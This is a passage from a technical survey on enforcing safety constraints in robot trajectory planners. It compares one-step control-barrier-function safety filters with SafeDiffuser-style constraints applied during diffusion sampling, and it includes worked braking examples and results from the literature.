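# Enforcing safety constraints over whole planning horizons in sampling-based trajectory planners

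## Trajectory planners, barrier functions and what a safe horizon means

A trajectory planner computes a sequence of states for a robot or vehicle to pass through, starting from its current state. The states may be positions on a floor or the joint angles of an arm, and they often include velocities. A sampling-based trajectory planner draws candidate sequences at random from a model, picks from or combines them, has the robot execute the first part of the result, and then replans from the robot's new state. In many recent planners, the model is a neural network trained on recorded motion. Such a network can produce fluent, plausible movement, but its training does not cover obstacles or height limits added later, so designers have to impose these constraints separately, while the robot plans or while it moves.

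In receding-horizon control, the robot replans after every step. In each cycle, it measures its current state, $x_0$, and the planner generates $H$ future states, $x_1$ to $x_H$. $H$ is called the horizon, and each planned state is called a waypoint. The robot applies the first control input, which should bring it close to $x_1$. It then measures its state again, and the planner generates a new plan from there. At ten steps a second, a plan with $H = 100$ covers ten seconds, and the robot uses only the first tenth of a second of it.

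Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, distinguish the open-loop trajectory, which is the plan at one instant, from the closed-loop trajectory, which is the path the robot follows over many replannings. The two can differ even when the model is perfect, because each new plan extends one step further than the last and may turn out differently.

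### Where the trajectories come from

Much of the work on safe generative planning builds on Diffuser, a planner that Janner, Du and colleagues presented in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Diffuser applies a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to motion. It treats a plan as a two-dimensional array in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. In training, the researchers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a plan, Diffuser fills the array with noise and removes it gradually over $K$ sampling steps, each of which revises all the waypoints at once.

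Janner and colleagues chose not to generate the states in order of time because a good next move depends on where the robot is going, so each state in a plan depends on later states as well as earlier ones. Diffuser handles a goal the way an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. After every sampling step, it overwrites the first waypoint with the measured state and the last with the goal, and the network fills in the waypoints between them. If the task has a reward instead of a goal, a second network predicts the plan's total reward, and Diffuser uses the gradient of that prediction to adjust the plan slightly at each sampling step.

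This procedure does not use an equation of motion to compute $x_{k+1}$ from $x_k$. The network learns from the training data how neighbouring waypoints fit together, so they fit only as well as it has learned this. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) write in *D-SafeMPC* that a key limitation of diffusion models in robotics is that they do not enforce safety or dynamics on their own.

Flow matching does the same job with a different kind of refinement. Lipman, Chen and colleagues set out the method in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), and it has since spread to images, video, speech, proteins and robotics, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) records. The network learns a velocity field, which assigns to each half-formed plan a direction in which to change. Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, give the version for planning. Take a sample of pure noise $\tau_0$ and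 a recorded trajectory $\tau_1$, and draw the straight line between them:

$$\tau_s = (1-s)\,\tau_0 + s\,\tau_1, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The velocity along this line is $\tau_1 - \tau_0$, and the network learns to predict it from $\tau_s$ and $s$. To generate a new plan, the planner samples noise and follows the predicted velocities from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$. The initial noise is the only source of randomness, and one or a few steps can be enough, whereas diffusion usually needs many.

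The other kind of learned model predicts only the next state from the current state and a control input, so a planner must apply it repeatedly to simulate a trajectory. The best-known sampling method for this is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Williams, Wagener and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran it with a small neural network as the dynamics model and drove a real vehicle aggressively around a track. The controller keeps a current guess at the best sequence of inputs. It adds many random perturbations to this sequence, simulates each variant forward to get a rollout, and scores each rollout with a cost. It then averages the perturbations to update its guess, giving much more weight to those with low-cost rollouts (the weighting formula appears with the case for barriers inside rollouts). The vehicle executes the first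 input, and the rest of the sequence, shifted by one step, becomes the next starting guess. Nine years later, *ProxPI* (2026) describes the same parallel evaluation of perturbed sequences and the same weighted average, and notes that MPPI needs no derivatives of the dynamics or the cost.

A rollout obeys its dynamics model by construction, whereas a diffused plan may not. Even so, the generative model does better on long tasks with little feedback. In the maze tests of Janner and colleagues, where a reward arrives only at the goal and a score of 100 matches a reference expert, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123 on three layouts. MPPI scored 33, 10 and 5, although it simulated with the true dynamics. Random perturbations of an input sequence rarely reach a goal hundreds of steps away.

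### Barrier functions

To talk about safety one needs a safe set, the states at which every constraint holds. The usual device is a function $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For an elliptical obstacle centred at $(a_0, b_0)$ with half-widths $a$ and $b$, and a robot at position $(p, q)$, one can take

$$h = \left(\frac{p-a_0}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{q-b_0}{b}\right)^2 - 1,$$

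which is zero on the obstacle's edge and grows with distance. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, use this constraint in their maze tests.

Knowing that $h$ is non-negative now is of limited use. The property wanted is forward invariance: a system that starts in the safe set stays in it for ever. One way to get it is to forbid $h$ from ever decreasing, but then a robot could never move closer to any obstacle than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object to such rules for restricting the system deep inside the safe set, where there is no danger. They limit the rate of decrease instead:

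$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ over time and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = c\,h$ with a positive constant $c$. Far from an obstacle $h$ may fall fast; near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in question, some available control input satisfies the inequality. Any controller that always picks such an input, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, keeps the system in the safe set.

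Ames and colleagues also show that the condition drives an unsafe state back towards the safe set. Outside the set, $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side of the inequality is positive and $h$ must increase. Generative planners depend on this because their plans begin as noise and violate almost every constraint. Ames and colleagues show the converse too, that if a system stays within a closed and bounded safe set, the inequality holds for some $\alpha$. The condition therefore excludes no such system when $\alpha$ is left free, but fixing $\alpha$ in advance can exclude safe behaviour.

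Digital controllers act at intervals, though, and Schilliger, Lew and colleagues (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC*, point out that approaches of this kind assume continuous enforcement, which no online controller can deliver. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over to discrete time, at the price of a harder optimisation problem in general. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, the condition is

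$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The decay rate $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of the barrier value that the robot may use up in one step.

It follows by induction that $h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$ for every $k$ in the horizon. Both sides are equal at $k = 0$. If the bound holds for some $k$, then the barrier condition and $1-\gamma \ge 0$ give $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^{k+1} h(x_0)$. If the robot starts in the safe set, $h(x_0) \ge 0$, so every later value is also non-negative. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $h(x_0) = 1$, the lower bound on $h$ is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three.

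| Step $k$ | Lowest allowed $h(x_k)$ | Most it may then lose in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

These values are lower bounds, and a robot moving away from an obstacle stays well above them. At $\gamma = 1$ the condition reduces to $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$, which only requires the next state to be safe. Smaller values of $\gamma$ make the condition stricter. For example, a plan in which $h$ drops from 1 to 0.3 in one step contains only safe states but violates the condition at $\gamma = 0.2$. Requiring every waypoint to be safe is therefore a different constraint from requiring the barrier condition along the whole plan, and papers differ in which one they impose.

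The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the length of a time step. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the barrier can fall to about 11% of its value in one second if each step lasts 0.1 s, and to about 0.001% if each step lasts 0.02 s. The discrete condition does not constrain the motion between $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$, so a fast robot could in principle hit a thin obstacle between two safe states.

### Sampling time and physical time

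A generative planner involves two kinds of time. Physical time runs along the plan, from $x_1$ to $x_H$, as the robot moves through the world. Sampling time runs from noise to the finished plan, during which the robot may not have moved at all. Janner and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both warn readers about this distinction and index the two separately. The following grid shows both for a planner with $H = 4$ and $K = 3$.

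| Waypoint | Start: noise | Sampling step 1 | Sampling step 2 | Sampling step 3: finished plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | never visited | never visited | never visited | the robot's next target |
| $x_2$ | never visited | never visited | never visited | a target only if no new plan replaces it |
| $x_3$ | never visited | never visited | never visited | a target only if no new plan replaces it |
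| $x_4$ | never visited | never visited | never visited | a target only if no new plan replaces it |

Each plan takes $H \times K$ cells to produce, not counting the initial noise. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) makes this count central to its criticism of earlier methods. On the largest maze it tests, $H$ is 384 and $K$ is 256, so each plan takes 98,304 cells. The finished plan keeps 384 of them, and a robot that replans at every step moves toward only one of those.

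A barrier condition can apply in either direction on the grid. In physical time, it compares $x_k$ with $x_{k+1}$ down the last column and limits how fast the robot approaches an obstacle. In sampling time, it follows a single waypoint from left to right and limits how that waypoint may change during denoising. Xiao and colleagues use a barrier in sampling time that steers each waypoint into the safe set by the end of generation. It treats the waypoint as a point that can move in any direction and ignores the robot's motion limits, so the robot may be unable to follow a plan whose waypoints are all safe. Yang and colleagues define one such failure, the local trap, as a finished plan in which the distance between two consecutive waypoints exceeds a chosen threshold. It arises when some waypoints get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours keep moving.

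MPPI has no grid of this sort. Its rollouts are complete simulated motions from the start, and the cells to count are waypoints times rollouts. (Papers on MPPI often write $K$ for the number of rollouts; here it always means sampling steps.)

### Three claims that go by the name of safety

When a paper calls its planner safe, it may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim, plan-level safety, is that $h(x_k) \ge 0$ at every waypoint of the finished plan. Checking it requires only evaluating $h$ at $H$ points, with no model of the robot. Xiao and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind and acknowledge that a gap remains between planning and control. When Yang and colleagues write of certifying the "executed path", they mean the waypoints of the final plan, not the unfinished ones generated before it.

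A stronger claim is that every state in the rollout is safe, where the rollout is a simulation of the planned control inputs through a dynamics model. This accounts for the robot's inertia and motor limits, to the extent that the model represents them correctly. With MPPI, however, the vehicle executes a weighted average of input sequences, and the planner hasn't simulated that average. If half the rollouts pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average may steer the vehicle into the pillar, even though each rollout was safe. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging might work poorly when there are several separate good routes, but they report seeing no problems in practice, even among obstacles.

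Execution-level safety means that every state the system actually visits satisfies the constraints, and it is what people near the robot care about. It depends on everything above, plus model error, disturbances and the low-level controller that tracks the plan. Jang and colleagues measured plan safety and execution safety separately in a simulated warehouse. SafeDiffuser's plans met the constraint, but 19% of its runs violated it in execution.

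Plan-level safety is not strictly necessary for execution-level safety either. If waypoint 300 lies inside a wall, the robot will normally have replanned many times before reaching it. The far end of a plan may therefore not need constraining, and the argument for filtering only the next action starts from this possibility.

### Feasibility and conservatism

A planning problem is feasible if at least one plan satisfies all its constraints. Zeng and colleagues describe this as an overlap between the states the robot can reach in the next step and the states the barrier condition permits. Lowering $\gamma$ shrinks the permitted region and keeps the robot further from danger, but if $\gamma$ is too low, the two regions no longer overlap and no feasible plan exists.

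Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later replanning. A planner with a short horizon can lack this property. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 8 metres from a wall, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A planner with a horizon of half a second still finds a plan in which every state is safe, because the car covers only about 4.4 metres in half a second of braking. Roughly 0.6 seconds later, no safe plan is left. Zeng and colleagues note that predictive controllers do not in general have recursive feasibility, and Jang and colleagues say that they do not establish it for theirs. The standard remedy, requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, is part of the case for constrained model predictive control.

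Conservatism occurs when constraints stricter than safety requires rule out safe behaviour or reduce performance. A low $\gamma$ is one cause. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) describes a less obvious one. Some planners combine several barrier functions into one using a smooth approximation to the minimum. Where two constraints are tight at once, the combined function can exclude states that satisfy both.

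### The usual tests

Most of the generative planners use the same few simulated tests. Janner and colleagues took Maze2D, Hopper and Walker2D from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for learning control, and created the block-stacking tasks themselves. None of these tests included the safety constraints discussed here until Xiao and colleagues added them, in a simple and a harder version for each test.

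| Test | Task | Simple constraint | Harder constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a point through a maze to a goal | Stay outside an ellipse | Stay outside a super-ellipse, with fourth powers in place of squares |
| Hopper | Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Keep the head below a roof | Keep further below the roof when rising fast |
| Walker2D | Make a two-legged robot walk forward | Keep the head below a roof | Keep further below the roof when rising fast |
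| Block stacking | Pick up and stack blocks with a seven-joint arm | Keep each joint angle within limits | Keep joint angle plus a multiple of joint speed within limits |

The harder versions are included because simple clipping can satisfy the easier ones. For example, to keep a hopper's head below a roof, one can clip every planned height that exceeds the limit. When the constraint limits height and upward speed together, it is unclear which of the two to clip.

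Xiao and colleagues used 384 waypoints and 256 sampling steps for the maze, plus 50 extra steps for their own methods, but 600 waypoints and only 20 sampling steps for both legged robots. The maze constraint covers only the added obstacles. The planner avoids the maze's own walls only as far as it has learned to, so a plan that cuts through a wall can still get a perfect safety score.

The tests also differ in how the robot uses the plan. Janner and colleagues ran their maze plans open loop, generating one plan and following it to the end, so the robot would head for an unsafe waypoint even if it came late in the plan. In the locomotion tests, they replanned as the robot moved, so it never executed most of each plan.

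## The case for filtering only the next action

A one-step safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. It tests the planner's proposed control input against a barrier condition at the robot's current state and, if the input fails, replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. The filter ignores the rest of the plan. Supporters of this design think that is fine because, with a valid barrier function, $h(x) \ge 0$ means that the robot can stay safe indefinitely from $x$. Keeping $h$ non-negative at each step is therefore enough, whatever the later part of the plan contains.

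### The program and its guarantee

The filter needs a model of the robot in which the control input enters linearly,

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes without any input and $g$ how the input alters that. If the planner proposes $u_{\text{plan}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \ \tfrac12\|u - u_{\text{plan}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

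The left side of the constraint is $\dot h$, so this is the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ again. The robot has just measured $x$, which leaves $u$ as the only unknown. The constraint is linear in $u$, and the problem is a small quadratic program, with seven unknowns for a seven-joint arm. (If the planner outputs waypoints, a tracking controller first turns $x_1$ into an input.)

With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution fits on a line. Let $s$ be the margin by which the planned input meets the condition, $s = \nabla h\cdot(f + g\,u_{\text{plan}}) + \alpha(h)$, and let $b = g^\top \nabla h$, the direction in which a change of input raises $\dot h$ fastest. If $s \ge 0$, the filter leaves the input alone. Otherwise it applies

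$$u = u_{\text{plan}} - \frac{s}{\|b\|^2}\,b .$$

The filter has the same guarantee as any control barrier function: the robot stays in the safe set as long as every state has an input within limits that satisfies the condition and the filter's output is Lipschitz continuous in the state (it changes at a bounded rate). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) adds that the gradient of $h$ must be non-zero wherever $h = 0$. The guarantee does not depend on the source of $u_{\text{plan}}$, which could be a diffusion model, a human driver or a random number generator.

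This argument depends on the program having a solution at every state and on $f$ and $g$ being correct. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) assume an accurate model in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* and note that this assumption is common in work on barrier functions. A solution at every state isn't quite enough for continuity, which, according to *SafeSpace* (2026), holds if at every state some input strictly satisfies all the constraints. A digital filter can instead use the discrete condition $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_k)$, where $x_{k+1}$ is the model's prediction.

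### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², so it needs $4^2/(2\times 2) = 4$ m to stop. The filter runs every 0.1 s, and the planner keeps proposing to hold the current speed.

The obvious barrier is the distance to the wall, $h = d$. In one step the car covers $0.1v$ metres. (Braking during the step shortens this by a centimetre at most, which the calculation ignores.) With $\gamma = 0.2$ the condition becomes

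$$d - 0.1v \ge 0.8d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v \le 2d.$$

This is a speed limit, and at 4 m/s it has no effect until the car is 2 m from the wall. To obey it from there, the car would have to lose a fifth of its speed in a tenth of a second. That takes 8 m/s² of braking, four times the car's maximum. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from that point, it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

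With $\gamma = 0.05$ the limit is $v \le 0.5d$, which binds at 8 m for a car moving at 4 m/s. The car must then lose 5% of its speed per step, which is 0.2 m/s at first and takes all of the available 2 m/s². It brakes more gently as it slows, and approaches the wall without touching it. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore makes the filter work, but the car starts to brake at twice its stopping distance, and the setting works only up to 4 m/s. At 6 m/s the limit binds at 12 m and requires 3 m/s², so the car cannot meet the condition, although it could still stop in 9 m.

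The problem comes from the choice of $h$. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the relative degree of a constraint as the number of times it must be differentiated before the control input appears. Distance has relative degree two, because its first derivative is $-v$ and braking appears only in the second. In the continuous program, $b$ is therefore zero and the filter has nothing to adjust.

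Their remedy is a high-order barrier function, which for relative degree two uses the chain

$$\psi_0 = h, \qquad \psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0), \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1).$$

The input appears in $\psi_2$, and the filter enforces $\psi_2 \ge 0$. This condition keeps $\psi_1$ non-negative if it starts non-negative, and $\psi_1 \ge 0$ does the same for $h$. The robot must therefore start with both $h$ and $\psi_1$ non-negative. A robot already on the edge and moving outwards fails this requirement whatever $\alpha_1$ is. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) points out that when $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are linear, motion at the limit $\psi_2 = 0$ is that of an overdamped spring, so $h$ settles towards zero without overshooting. *Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) gives the discrete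 version, which replaces derivatives with differences between steps.

If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both linear with the same rate $c$, the filter requires the car to brake at a rate of at least $2cv - c^2d$. The largest $c$ that the brakes can support from 4 m/s is about 1.36 per second, and braking then begins at 5.9 m, which is better than 8 m. But with $c$ fixed, the peak braking grows in proportion to the initial speed, so a faster car again needs more braking than it has. The high-order construction makes the input appear in the program but does not account for the input's limits.

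Xiao and Belta ran into this conflict in a simulation of a car travelling at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another travelling at 13.9 m/s, with a minimum gap of 10 m. They multiplied $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ by a factor $p$, which they reduced until the required braking fell within the limit. Linear functions worked with $p = 1$, and after 20 seconds the gap was within a millimetre of the minimum. Quadratic functions worked with $p = 0.02$, and after the same time the gap was still 13 m above the minimum.

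A better barrier builds the brakes into $h$ itself. The stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/4$, so let $h = d - v^2/4$, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. With braking $u$,

$$\dot h = -v\left(1 - \tfrac{u}{2}\right).$$

The input now appears in the first derivative of $h$. Full braking, $u = 2$, makes $\dot h = 0$, which satisfies the barrier condition at any speed whenever $h \ge 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, the car can stay at 4 m/s until it is 4 m from the wall and then brake fully. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the filter starts braking at 6 m, gently at first.

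| Barrier | Setting | Filter first acts at | Most braking required | Result from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | 2 m | 8 m/s² | Hits the wall at 2.8 m/s |
| $d$ | $\gamma = 0.05$ | 8 m | 2 m/s² | Creeps up to the wall |
| $d$, high-order | $c = 1.36$ per second | 5.9 m | 2 m/s² | Creeps up to the wall |
| $d - v^2/4$ | $\gamma = 1$ | 4 m | 2 m/s² | Stops at the wall |
| $d - v^2/4$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | 6 m | just under 2 m/s² | Stops just short of the wall |

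The last barrier is negative at some states where the car hasn't hit the wall yet but will, such as 3 m away at 4 m/s. A valid barrier has to exclude these states, and $h = d$ includes them. The program is equally easy to solve in every row of the table. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that using a barrier function is the easy part, and the main challenge is constructing one that is valid when the inputs have limits.

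### Where valid barriers come from

The car's barrier is an example of a general method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe. The designer chooses an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking, and simulates it from each state. The smallest distance to danger during the simulation is the value of $h$ for that state. Under mild smoothness conditions, $h$ is a valid barrier, and the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the barrier condition. Barriers of this type are now usually called backup barriers. Their weakness is that they account only for the chosen manoeuvre. If the car could swerve round the wall from 3 m, a barrier based on braking would still rule that state out.

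Hamilton–Jacobi reachability removes this weakness by taking the best manoeuvre of all. It computes

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \inf_{t}\ \ell(x_t),$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance to danger: the largest value, over all possible input sequences, of the smallest distance along the resulting path. For the car this gives $d - v^2/4$ again. The states with $V \ge 0$ are all those from which the robot can stay safe, and no valid barrier can cover more. A controller derived directly from $V$ never lets it fall, however, which is as restrictive as forbidding a robot to approach any obstacle. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, changed the definition so that the value may fall at a limited rate, like a barrier function. The result fits into the same quadratic program, respects the input limits and tolerates bounded disturbances.

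The drawback is the computation needed to find $V$. The standard method solves for it on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the grid sizes for 101 points per variable: 10,201 points for two variables, over $10^8$ for four and over $10^{12}$ for six. A seven-joint arm has fourteen variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need about $10^{28}$ points. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015), Chen and Tomlin put the practical limit at around five variables. Their method handles more, but only for systems that split into independent parts.

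DeepReach, a method by Bansal and Tomlin, avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the equation that $V$ obeys at states sampled from across the space. Few of these states lie near the boundary between safe and doomed states, where accuracy matters most. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate more states near this boundary. A trajectory that only just stays safe must run parallel to the edge of the constraint at the instant it touches it, because otherwise it would cross. So they search for points on the edge where the vehicle can move exactly along it. From each point they integrate backwards in time, choosing the input at every moment with Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that optimal trajectories satisfy. The states along these paths, randomly displaced sideways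 by up to 10 cm, make up 60% of the training data.

They tested this on a racing car model with eight state variables, on an oval track with edges 3 m either side of the centre line. For comparison, they trained the same networks with uniformly sampled boundary points.

| Measure | Network and training | Uniform sampling | Pontryagin sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2 layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.66 | 0.30 |
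| Failure rate | 3 layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Failure rate, 4.5 s horizon | 3 layers, 70,000 epochs | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Failure rate, 6 s horizon | 3 layers, 70,000 epochs | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Overlap with reference safe set | 2 layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Overlap with reference safe set | 3 layers, 70,000 epochs | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With longer training, the two methods converge and the failure rate falls to 0.08. Dallas and colleagues put a learned filter into a real drive-by-wire car, which a human raced around the oval. The car stayed on the track. The filter cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm before the turns, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians. Each filter computation took around 3 ms.

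These are good results for a filter, but a failure rate of 8% is far from the theorem's guarantee. The reference safe set is itself an approximation by a larger network, since nobody can compute the exact set for eight variables. *ConDR* (2026) trains its network to err towards caution, because errors in the other direction label unsafe states as safe. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) maintains that a learned barrier needs formal verification before anyone can rely on it.

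### Short-sightedness

Dallas and colleagues call standard barrier filters myopic because they use only the current state and may intervene late and abruptly. Liu and colleagues likewise find single-step programs too aggressive. The car with $h = d$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ behaves as they describe.

The reply is that the barrier didn't account for enough of the future, and the filter only enforced it. With $h = d - v^2/4$, the same one-step program brakes in time. The racing car also slowed down before each turn, although its filter solved for only a single input. The look-ahead happens offline, when $h$ is computed.

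This reply is convincing for a fixed track. It is weaker where obstacles move or appear, because the value function has to be solved again for every new arrangement. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train one network for a whole family of obstacle layouts. They cap the distance measure so that obstacles beyond a known range provably cannot affect the value, which lets the network look only at a window around the robot. Preparing a new scene takes milliseconds. *SAFTER* (2026) simulates a backup manoeuvre in every control cycle instead. With 120 lidar rays and 20 future instants, that means evaluating 2,400 barriers per cycle, and the filter is no longer so small. (Predictive safety filters go further and optimise a short backup trajectory online.)

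### Programs with no solution

If no input satisfies the constraint, the quadratic program has no solution, but the robot still needs an input. Proponents of filtering can reply that a valid barrier, by definition, guarantees an admissible input at every state with $h \ge 0$, so infeasibility at such a state is evidence that the barrier is invalid. With a backup barrier, the designer also knows one admissible input, the backup manoeuvre.

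Filtering only the next action is therefore enough when there is one barrier and the model is accurate. Two barriers can each be valid and still conflict, for instance when a car has to brake for an obstacle ahead but must not brake because a lorry is close behind. The designer then needs a single barrier for both constraints, which is harder to compute. A disturbance can also push the robot out of the set, where the condition requires $h$ to rise, and the motors may be too weak to make it rise.

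### Planners that fight their filters

A planner that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe move. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes the resulting chatter, in which the controller repeatedly drives the system toward the boundary and the filter pushes it back. This rapid switching can itself cause a violation, because the model's error bounds may not hold when inputs change quickly. Lowering $\gamma$ helps because the filter then acts earlier and more gently.

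A safety filter can cause worse problems than chatter. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, prove that a filter can make a stable system oscillate or diverge without breaking the constraint. Their example is a linear model of a 1,725 kg car with a filter that keeps the sideslip angle, between the car's heading and its direction of travel, below 2°. The car is stable without the filter, and at speeds below 12.9 m/s it still returns to straight driving from any state with the filter on. At 30 m/s and zero sideslip, the filtered car recovers only if it is turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip below 2° by steering ever harder, and the car spins faster and faster. An active filter fixes how $h$ changes but leaves the rest of the state free, so Kiss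 and colleagues recommend checking whether that free motion dies away or grows before relying on the filter for recovery.

A robot can also get stuck. If the goal lies directly behind a pillar, the nearest safe input may be to stand still in front of the pillar. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filtered controller got stuck this way at a point on the edge of a round obstacle, which attracted trajectories from a region of starting positions. After the researchers trained the controller with its filter in place, every trajectory they ran reached the goal.

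Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of the problem for learned policies in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They controlled a real arm with two vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. With an obstacle in the way, each model tried 20 times to put a sponge in a basket and 20 times to close a drawer. Without a filter, the arm collided in every run. A one-step barrier filter eliminated the collisions, but one model then completed only 5% of its runs on each task and the other 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training data did not cover.

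Huang and colleagues kept the same filter and changed the training data. When they used the same number of demonstrations but varied the paths to the goal, success rose to between 65% and 75%, still without collisions. Demonstrations of people steering around obstacles raised success to between 75% and 90%. The filter was still needed with this data. When they switched it off for the sponge task, the model trained on varied paths collided in 20% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The model trained on obstacle avoidance collided in 35% and 65%, respectively.

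## The case for constraining every state while the plan is generated

The policies on the robot arm could not plan around their filter's corrections. A generative planner's output can be corrected early in sampling, while the network still has many steps left to fit the rest of the plan around the correction. SafeDiffuser, which Xiao and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published at ICLR in 2025, corrects every waypoint at every sampling step. It needs no retraining, even for obstacles new to the network, and no model of the robot.

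### Denoising as a control problem

Let $x_k^i$ be waypoint $k$ after $i$ sampling steps, so that $x_k^0$ is noise and $x_k^K$ belongs to the finished plan. At each step the diffusion model proposes a new position for the waypoint. Call the proposed change $v_k$, counting one sampling step as one unit of sampling time $s$. Xiao and colleagues treat the waypoint as a point that moves according to

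$$\frac{dx_k}{ds} = \nu_k ,$$

where the planner may choose $\nu_k$ freely. Setting $\nu_k = v_k$ gives back the ordinary diffusion model. SafeDiffuser instead does the following at each sampling step:

1. The network denoises the current plan and draws a sample, which is the proposed plan.
2. The planner subtracts the current plan from the proposed one to get $v_k$ for every waypoint.
3. A quadratic program finds the changes $\nu_k$ closest to $v_k$ that satisfy a barrier condition.
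4. Each waypoint moves by $\nu_k$, and the corrected plan goes into the next sampling step.

The program in the third step is

$$\min_{\nu}\ \sum_{k}\|\nu_k - v_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x_k)\cdot\nu_k + \varepsilon\,\big(h(x_k) - c\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a positive rate and $c$ a small safety margin.

This looks like the one-step filter's program with $f = 0$ and $g$ equal to the identity, but the barrier acts in sampling time. The term $\nabla h\cdot\nu_k$ is the rate at which $h$ changes while the network revises the waypoint. The program does not include the robot's mass, motors or top speed.

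Leaving out the dynamics makes the program's constraints much easier to satisfy, because a waypoint can move in any direction at any speed, while the car in front of the wall might not be able to brake hard enough. With one constraint, a solution exists wherever the gradient of $h$ is non-zero.

Solving the program numerically is slow, so Xiao and colleagues also give a closed-form version. For each waypoint it considers only the two constraints with the smallest barrier values. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the amounts by which the proposed change falls short of each condition. If correcting for one constraint also satisfies the other, the planner adds $(m_1/\|g_1\|^2)\,g_1$ or its counterpart for the second constraint. Otherwise it adds $\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2$, with the multipliers from

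$$\begin{pmatrix} g_1\cdot g_1 & g_1\cdot g_2\\ g_1\cdot g_2 & g_2\cdot g_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1\\ \lambda_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_1\\ m_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

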